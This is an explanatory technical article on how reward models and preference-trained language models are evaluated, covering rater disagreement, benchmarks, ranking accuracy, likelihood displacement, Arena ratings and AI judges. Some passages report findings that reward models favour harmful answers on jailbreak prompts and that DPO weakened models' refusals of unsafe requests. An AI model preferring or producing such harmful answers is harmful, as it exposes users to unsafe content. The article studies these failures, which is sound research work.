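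High accuracy on held-out labels can also reflect habits that the labellers share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same group of people who had trained it. Success shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people, but their judgements may miss what the developers care about. In that project, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers on only 46% of summaries. (Labellers were choosing the best of four responses, so chance agreement was 25%.)

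### Why raters differ

The standard approach treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* using two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. They called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

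Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and labelled the likely reasons for the disagreement. The most common was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts were a factor in about a fifth of the pairs in each dataset, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Some pairs had several causes. The percentages are imprecise because each is based on only 50 pairs, and the researchers inferred the reasons from the text without asking the annotators. Still, the results are good reason to doubt that most disagreement comes from carelessness.

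Zhang, Wang and colleagues next tested whether reward models could distinguish divided pairs from pairs on which people agreed. An ordinary reward model can indicate division only by giving the two responses similar scores. The researchers compared ordinary models with one that was trained on how many annotators chose each option and predicts a mean and a variance for each response. In the table, "detection" is the probability that the model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 50%.

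| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy | Detection of divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every label | 64.8% | 43.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 65.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 63.8% | 40.0% |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 61.5% |

The best ordinary model and the mean-and-variance model have almost identical accuracy, but only the latter can detect disagreement among annotators at all, and its 61.5% on that task is modest. The ordinary models were also overconfident on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On those pairs, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed.

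### What a single score does to a divided population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the person's income, the instructions they received or their mood that day. Its main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of government aid, while richer students would rather read about something else.

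Suppose 80% of the raters are from richer families and slightly prefer the answer that leaves out the grant. The other 20% strongly prefer the answer that mentions it, because the grant could decide whether they can afford college. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these choices learns a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, in favour of leaving the grant out. Its accuracy on this pair is 80%, which is the ceiling. It is also perfectly calibrated, because it predicts the same 80% preference rate that the raters show.

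A problem arises when a developer trains a policy on this score, because the policy that maximises the usual objective multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.1, that factor is 4 to the power of 10, or about a million. If the reference model gave each answer equally often, the fully trained policy would mention the grant roughly once in a million replies. Real training may stop well short of this, but it still moves the policy from a four-to-one majority towards near-certainty. The reward model's test results don't reveal the problem, because both its accuracy and its calibration are as good as they can be.

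The low-income students lose out partly because a comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how much they cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences could hand control to a small group with extreme views, so it isn't automatically the right fix.

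They also prove that Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited data and random pairs of responses, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its score is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its score is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, even though most raters prefer A to B.

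On pairs of A and B, this reward model has an accuracy of 40%, while a scorer that followed the majority would get 60%. More data from the same source won't help. But if the developers had left C out of the dataset, the model would have ranked A first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses people compared them with. This is another reason to test on responses like those the policy will write.

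Hidden context also arises when developers combine data labelled for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with HH-RLHF, training reward models on its helpfulness half, its harmlessness half and both together. They measured each model's accuracy on the helpfulness test set and how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

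| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Prefers the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary, both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Distribution of scores, both | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Distribution of scores, both, cautious | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The last two rows use the same model, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In the cautious version, the researchers rated each response by a score near the bottom of its range, so a response that was very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other got a low rating. This more than halved the preference for harmful answers without changing accuracy on helpfulness. Without the cautious rule, this model chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did.

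Evaluators with several votes per pair can check for these problems by reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which raters agreed, pairs on which they disagreed, and each relevant group of raters. For the college chatbot, the breakdown by group would show that the reward model is right for every richer student and wrong for every low-income one.

### RewardBench 2

Many developers avoid the problem of disagreement by testing reward models on questions with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the current successor to RewardBench, contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so chance accuracy is 25%.

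| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the right answer | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs checked the constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority voting, then manual checks | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then manual checks | 96.7 | 88.1 |
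| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | | | **84.1** | **79.5** |

The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good scorer should rate every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. The domain's score therefore combines accuracy with a check that the gap between right and wrong answers' scores is larger than the spread among the right ones.

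Accuracy on four-way questions can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs. Under the extension of Bradley–Terry that Thies and colleagues used, a scorer with a 72% chance of ranking the correct response above any one wrong response has only a 46% chance of ranking it above all three. By the same calculation, 84% accuracy on four-way questions corresponds to about 94% on pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Chinese company Skywork has the best score in the paper, 84.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the training data for this family of models, a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of which people and language models curated.

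*Skill-RM* (2026) has since raised the score to 85.0%. Its system gives Qwen3.5-27B, an open general-purpose model, a written procedure for judging responses and a library of rubrics, checklists and tools. The model looks up what it needs, records its evidence on each criterion and then decides. Without the procedure, the same model scored 81.1%, and 77.7% when the researchers pasted the library into its prompt. The system scored 86.0% when it also received material written for individual questions, but the paper reports this result separately because other scorers don't normally get that help.

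These leaders are too close to separate. Treating each domain's score as a simple proportion gives Skywork's average a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% interval of 82% to 86%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the precise instructions and Ties domains, which contain 14% of the prompts but get a third of the weight because the benchmark averages the six domains equally. If every prompt counted equally, Skywork's score would be about 89%. Comparing the two systems' answers question by question might settle which is better.

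Papers also change the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, develops its method on 100 prompts from each of the other domains, and tests on the rest. Dropping Ties would widen Skywork's lead over the runner-up in the original paper from 2.0 points to 4.2. The split leaves only 60 test prompts for precise instructions, where a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 12 points. *Beyond Rubrics* averages three runs, which reduces randomness in the judge's answers but not the error from having so few prompts.

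Even with identical tests, a high score on RewardBench 2 is not evidence that a scorer agrees with people. Malik and colleagues considered human preferences too subjective, so they chose questions where they could establish which response was right. Disagreement between people therefore doesn't lower the ceiling, and a perfect scorer gets 100% if the labels are correct. But people sometimes prefer a confident error to a correct answer, and a scorer that predicted this would lose points. In the safety domain, the right response is the one that follows the team's own rules on when a model should refuse, which some users would dispute.

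The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 picked the right response out of four 75.3% of the time on RewardBench 2, which corresponds to about 90% on pairs, but it scored 65.1% on MultiPref, where the labels are people's votes. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the voters disagreed with one another, and the two tests also contain different questions. A developer who wants to claim that a model agrees with people needs a test scored against people's choices, such as MultiPref or the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

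## Scoring the policy on existing preference pairs

RewardBench 2 and PPE test reward models, but users get their answers from the policy. To score the policy on existing pairs, an evaluator needs the policy's log-probability for each response. The policy assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities is the response's log-probability. Outsiders can calculate this for open models but usually not for commercial ones, because their developers rarely release the probabilities of text that a user supplies.

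Two measures use these totals. In the formulas, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model:

ranking accuracy = share of pairs where log π(chosen) > log π(rejected)

implicit reward accuracy = share of pairs where log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen) > log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)

Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses. Implicit reward accuracy compares how much training has changed each response's log-probability. Its name comes from DPO, which treats β times that change as the response's reward. Because β multiplies both rewards, it doesn't affect the result.

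Suppose training moves the chosen response's log-probability from −120 to −115 and the rejected one's from −110 to −112. The chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 2, so the pair counts as correct under implicit reward accuracy. But −115 is still below −112, so the pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy. Before training, the policy was about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and after training it is still about 20 times as likely.

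| Chosen response | Rejected response | Implicit reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 → −115 | −110 → −112 | Right | Wrong |
| −120 → −125 | −110 → −130 | Right | Right |
| −100 → −105 | −120 → −112 | Wrong | Right |

In the second row, both measures count the pair as right even though the policy has become about 150 times less likely to write the response people preferred. In the third, training made the preferred response less likely and the rejected one more likely, but the reference model favored the preferred response by such a wide margin that the policy still ranks the pair correctly. A ranking accuracy of 65% therefore shows little about the effect of training until the evaluator has scored the reference model on the same pairs. If the reference model also gets 65%, preference training may have contributed nothing.

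Papers use different names for these measures, so it helps to check the formula. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call implicit reward accuracy "contextual preference accuracy." They prove that it falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most the square root of twice the excess DPO loss, which is the loss on new pairs minus the lowest loss any predictor could reach. If the excess loss is 0.01, for example, the accuracy is within about 14 percentage points of the best possible. They add that a high score does not show that the policy writes better responses, since both responses in a pair may have lost probability.

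Implicit reward accuracy also varies a lot with the test data. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on UltraFeedback. The length-adjusted implicit rewards were higher for the chosen response in 71–81% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but in only 53–60% of HH-RLHF pairs. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 55%, while a dedicated reward model of the same size scored 70%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that implicit rewards often generalise worse than separate reward models. A policy may therefore write well even if its implicit reward is poor at scoring text.

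### Length

Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability, because it multiplies the probability by at most 1. If a policy's tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a 20-token reply scores −20 and a 120-token reply scores −120. People often choose the longer response, so this length penalty lowers ranking accuracy.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues give an extreme case in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). In an HH-RLHF conversation about VPN services, the chosen reply was a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one was "You're welcome." Their reference model gave the rejected reply a log-probability 458 higher.

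The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 over 100 tokens and the rejected one has −110 over 55, the averages are −1.2 and −2.0, and the order reverses. The corrected score measures how predictable the tokens are on average. But as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to generate text from normalised probabilities. The corrected order therefore does not describe what the policy is likely to write, so evaluators should report both the raw and normalised scores.

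Normalisation can affect the score more than the choice of model does. On the test half of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies labelled by upvotes, every model that Chen and colleagues tested scored 23–25% without normalisation and 41–45% with it. Without normalisation, always picking the reply to which the model assigned the lower probability would have scored about 76%.

Some papers treat the two versions as interchangeable. *AMaPO* defines ranking accuracy by raw probabilities, then says that the margins used by most DPO-style methods give the same order. But methods that divide by length can give a different order, as the example of −120 and −110 shows.

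### Observed and ideal accuracy

Chen and colleagues scored more than a dozen open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, on samples from six preference datasets. Four of the models had preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. All are now old, and small by current standards.

Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60% on most of the datasets. On HH-RLHF's test pairs, the four models scored 51–53% with length normalisation and 46–47% without it. The main exception was a synthetic dataset on which three of them reached about 95% with normalisation. Their UltraFeedback scores of 1–4% aren't comparable with the others, because a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing does 4% of the time.

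Preference training made almost no difference to how Zephyr ranked the responses in each pair. With normalisation, Zephyr scored 49.5% on HH-RLHF before DPO and 50.9% after, and on the Alpaca Farm dataset it went from 54.5% to 54.3%. With samples of 1,000 pairs, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

To find out what perfect training would achieve, Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the policy that exactly optimises the DPO or RLHF objective:

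π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) = π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

Here π* is the perfectly trained policy and α is the share of people who prefer the chosen response. The policy ranks the pair correctly if the result is above 1, and the idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

Even a perfectly trained policy can rank a pair in the wrong order, because the objective also rewards staying close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 12 higher than the chosen one, and β is 0.1. The trained policy then ranks the chosen response higher only if more than 77% of people prefer it. With β at 0.01, a 54% majority would be enough.

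Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal on Alpaca Farm pairs, which have four human votes each. They didn't know every developer's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median result, with the range in brackets.

| Model | Observed, normalised | Ideal, normalised | Observed, raw | Ideal, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
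| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |

The gaps between observed and median ideal accuracy range from 19 to 59 points, but they overstate how badly training failed. The ideal policy has been trained on these pairs and the votes on them, whereas the real models may not have been. The calculation also treats a 4–0 vote as if 99.9% of people agreed. If the true split were 84–16, four voters would still be unanimous half the time. At a β of 0.1, perfect training would then shift the log-probability gap by 17, not the 69 used in the calculation.

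### Why DPO rarely corrects the order

A separate experiment avoids both problems by using pairs the model trained on. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked how the models ranked the responses in 1,000 training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the policy widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model began to overfit.

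A short theorem shows how the loss can fall without correcting the order. For a single pair, the DPO loss is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−β × (g + c)))

where g is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and c is the reference model's log-probability for the *rejected* response minus that for the chosen one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so g + c is zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The order becomes correct when g reaches zero, at which point the loss is ln(1 + exp(−βc)).

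With β at 0.1 and c at 12, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to about 0.263 before the policy ranks it correctly. In the first row of the earlier table, c is 10, so the loss must fall to 0.313. Training has cut it by more than 40%, to 0.403, but the pair is still in the wrong order. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a margin of 12 stays correct until its loss rises above 1.46. The average loss over a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how many pairs are in the right order.

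For the VPN pair, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ if β were 0.1. After training, the loss averaged 3.05 across three runs. This is above 0.693, so training had on average moved the pair in the wrong direction.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why training tends to stall before the order flips. DPO pushes on a pair in proportion to the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. That probability starts at 50% and shrinks as the gap improves. With β = 0.1, it has fallen to 23% when a pair with c = 12 is about to flip, and to below 1% for a pair with c = 50.

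Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives on pairs that the reference model ranks badly enough. This conclusion seems too strong, because the formula for the perfectly trained policy is the same for both methods and leaves the same pairs in the wrong order. Their result is better understood as a limitation of the objective the two methods share.

Some policies score above 60%, however. In *AMaPO*, versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained with DPO scored 65–82% on UltraFeedback pairs similar to their training data. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* also found that preference training brought newer Qwen, Llama and Gemma models' rankings of responses closer to the target order. People did not supply the correct order in either case, so these results are evidence that training can change a policy's rankings, but not that the rankings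 match human preference.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

A policy with higher ranking accuracy doesn't always write better answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a Pythia 2.8B model's answers to 500 prompts at several points during DPO. At first, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the model's weights moved further from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this.

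Chen and colleagues then trained versions of the model with the reference model's influence on the loss set from zero to twice its normal strength. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when that influence was strong. They suspect that pushing the two responses' probabilities too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in its original training. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. They also measured distance by how far the weights had moved, so developers can't use the result to choose a KL divergence at which to stop trusting ranking accuracy.

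Better rankings do not always lead to better answers in newer models either. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, a Llama 8B model trained with PL-DPO, one of the methods that improved rankings, won only 48.6% of comparisons with the model it started from. A 3B model trained with the same method won 68.9%.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a study of summarisation, shows that the same human comparisons can produce policies of different quality. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO directly on the comparisons beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers also used those comparisons to train a reward model, which then labelled the policy's own summaries for DPO. This raised the win rate to 56.1% with the same loss function and the same number of training steps.

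### What high and low scores show

Chen and colleagues do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They point out that a model could learn to classify pairs very well and still write badly.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. Three responses are worth 1, 2 and 0 points, and the policy is too simple to represent their correct order. After DPO training on 60 comparisons, 50 of them between the responses worth 1 and 0, the policy gave the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. If each comparison favours the more valuable response, the policy's ranking accuracy on those comparisons is 83%. But the best response is the least likely, and the policy's answers are worth 0.9 points on average, less than the 1.0 it would get by choosing at random.

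When the data instead contained ten comparisons of each pair, the probabilities were 21%, 48% and 31%. Ranking accuracy fell to 67%, but the average answer was worth 1.17 points. The better policy had the lower ranking accuracy because that metric depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. A policy that usually answers the egg question with "Boil it for six minutes, then put it in cold water" gives nearly the same good advice as response A. But it may still rank the pair wrongly, because it can assign a lower probability to A's exact wording than to B's.

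Style can also produce a low score. *AMaPO* reports results on RM-Bench, a test that varies response style separately from quality. A Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO ranked 92% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, 57% when the styles matched, and 15% when the better response had the worse style. Its errors depended heavily on style, even though its 55% average is close to chance. An evaluator should therefore break down a low average by length and style before drawing conclusions about the policy.

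A low score is more worrying when the responses are ones the policy might write. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a policy that ranks the wrong one first will usually give the wrong answer. Pairs sampled from the policy are also more informative than pairs written by other models, though any single long response is still improbable. If the policy scores well below its reference model on the same pairs, preference training has made the rankings worse, whatever the absolute score.

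### Likelihood displacement

Neither accuracy shows whether the chosen response became less likely, as it did in the second row of the earlier table. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the training loss. The lost probability must go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

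They first produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". "No" was much more likely than "Never" before training, and training made it even more likely relative to "Never", so the pair would be correct under both accuracy measures.

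This happens because of how language models choose words. The model turns the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, and has another vector for each token. The more closely the two line up, the more likely the token. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may line up better with "Yes" than with "No".

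For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two responses in a pair. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the group with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

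Displacement can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, and labelled refusals as preferred. The model already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on test prompts. Gemma 2B IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

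Researchers have since found displacement in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on held-out test pairs as well as training pairs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for two passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely on the first pass, 99.99% became even less likely on the second. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers one reason. A DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, so even a response that usually wins can lose probability once those rewards overstate its chances.

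Displacement is a particular concern in mathematics, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that in the later stages of DPO on reasoning tasks, the implicit reward of rejected answers fell sharply while that of correct answers stopped rising. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning.

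In ordinary conversation, displacement is often less harmful than you would expect from the probabilities. Im and colleagues looked at individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in a response had typically fallen by about 10. That drop alone makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, yet the policy can still write almost the same answer with a different word in that place. The model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7%, but its scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by an average of 3.3 points.

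An evaluator can check for displacement with almost no extra work by reporting the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability alongside the two accuracies. If the log-probability falls, probability has moved to other responses. These could be rewordings of the same answer or, as with Llama 3's refusals, opposite answers. To find out which, the evaluator has to generate new responses from the policy and judge them.

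## Measuring win rates with human and AI judges

A win-rate test starts with prompts that were not used in training and that resemble the requests the claim covers. The policy and a baseline model each answer every prompt, with the settings users would get. A judge reads both answers without knowing which system wrote which, then picks one or calls a tie. Judges may favour the answer shown in a particular position, so the evaluator puts the policy's answer first on a random half of the prompts. The evaluator also removes anything that identifies a system, such as a mention of its developer.

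The right baseline depends on the claim. The evaluator compares the policy with its reference model to find out what preference training changed, and with users' current system to find out whether they would be better off switching.

Suppose the policy wins 275 of 500 comparisons, or 55%. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59%. We can conclude that judges prefer the policy, though perhaps only slightly. Reducing the margin of error to ±2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons.

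Win rate, like held-out accuracy, depends on how the evaluator counts ties. If the policy wins 225 comparisons, loses 175 and ties 100, its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 56% if ties are excluded, and 45% if ties count as losses. Evaluators should publish the number of wins, losses and ties.

A win rate compares two systems, so it doesn't show that either is good. A policy that wins 55% of comparisons may give wrong answers to most prompts if the baseline's answers are worse. It may also have lower ranking accuracy than a policy that wins less often.

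### Putting many win rates on one scale

The best-known ratings of language models come from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. By 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with one strength, β, for each language model, because average win rates would favor models that happened to face weak opponents.

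Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, give the usual conversion from strengths to ratings:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β / ln(10)

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% win rate. A lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, and a lead of 10 points means only 51.4%. The 55% win rate in the example above corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

Ratings can be used to compare models that have not been compared directly. Suppose model A beats a weak baseline 90% of the time and model B beats it 95% of the time. The gap is only 5 points because the baseline is weak. Their odds against the baseline are 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, so B should beat A with odds of 19 to 9, or 68% of the time.

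That prediction assumes preferences are consistent. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can represent their choices. The method also needs a representative sample of comparisons that connects all the models, either directly or through other models.

As with reward model scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so the 1000 in the formula is arbitrary. A rating of 1,400 has no meaning without the ratings of the other models. If every model became more persuasive or less honest by the same amount, the ratings might not change.

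Human voters can have order biases too. In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its ratings formula. Zilinskas and colleagues found no order bias on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, where the first model won 49.94% of decisive votes.

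### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A rating can also mislead when developers choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model, see the scores privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

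Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the 1,069 score benefits from that noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. By a rough calculation, picking the highest score from 27 identical models with that margin would add about 20 points, enough to make a 50% win rate look like 53%.

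Arena had a better case against the paper's simulation, which put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. The bias does shrink if new votes come to outnumber those used to choose the released version.

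When the versions really differ, new votes don't remove the advantage. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model this way, but "best" means the one Arena's voters liked most. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena then had to add the publicly downloadable version separately.

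Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena's data was uneven. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but not that human voters would respond as strongly.

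Arena denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to all developers. Since September 2025 it has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately. A developer who cites an Arena rating should therefore say how many versions it tested.

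### AI judges

Human votes are slow and expensive, so most developers use AI judges for routine tests. Evaluators check an AI judge by giving it comparisons that people have already judged and counting how often it picks the same answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The table shows six of them. MT-Bench contains human experts' preferences, and JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Order bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

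| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Order bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 points |

Newer models are far better than GPT-4o (2024) at recognising correct answers, but they agree with people only slightly more often than it does. Much of this is probably because people disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. The team also turned off reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges may do better in normal use.

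Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement is misleading because it includes agreement by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench is 0.51, which looks much less impressive than 85% agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77 at the reported chance agreement of about a third. The agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from judges picking a winner in those comparisons.

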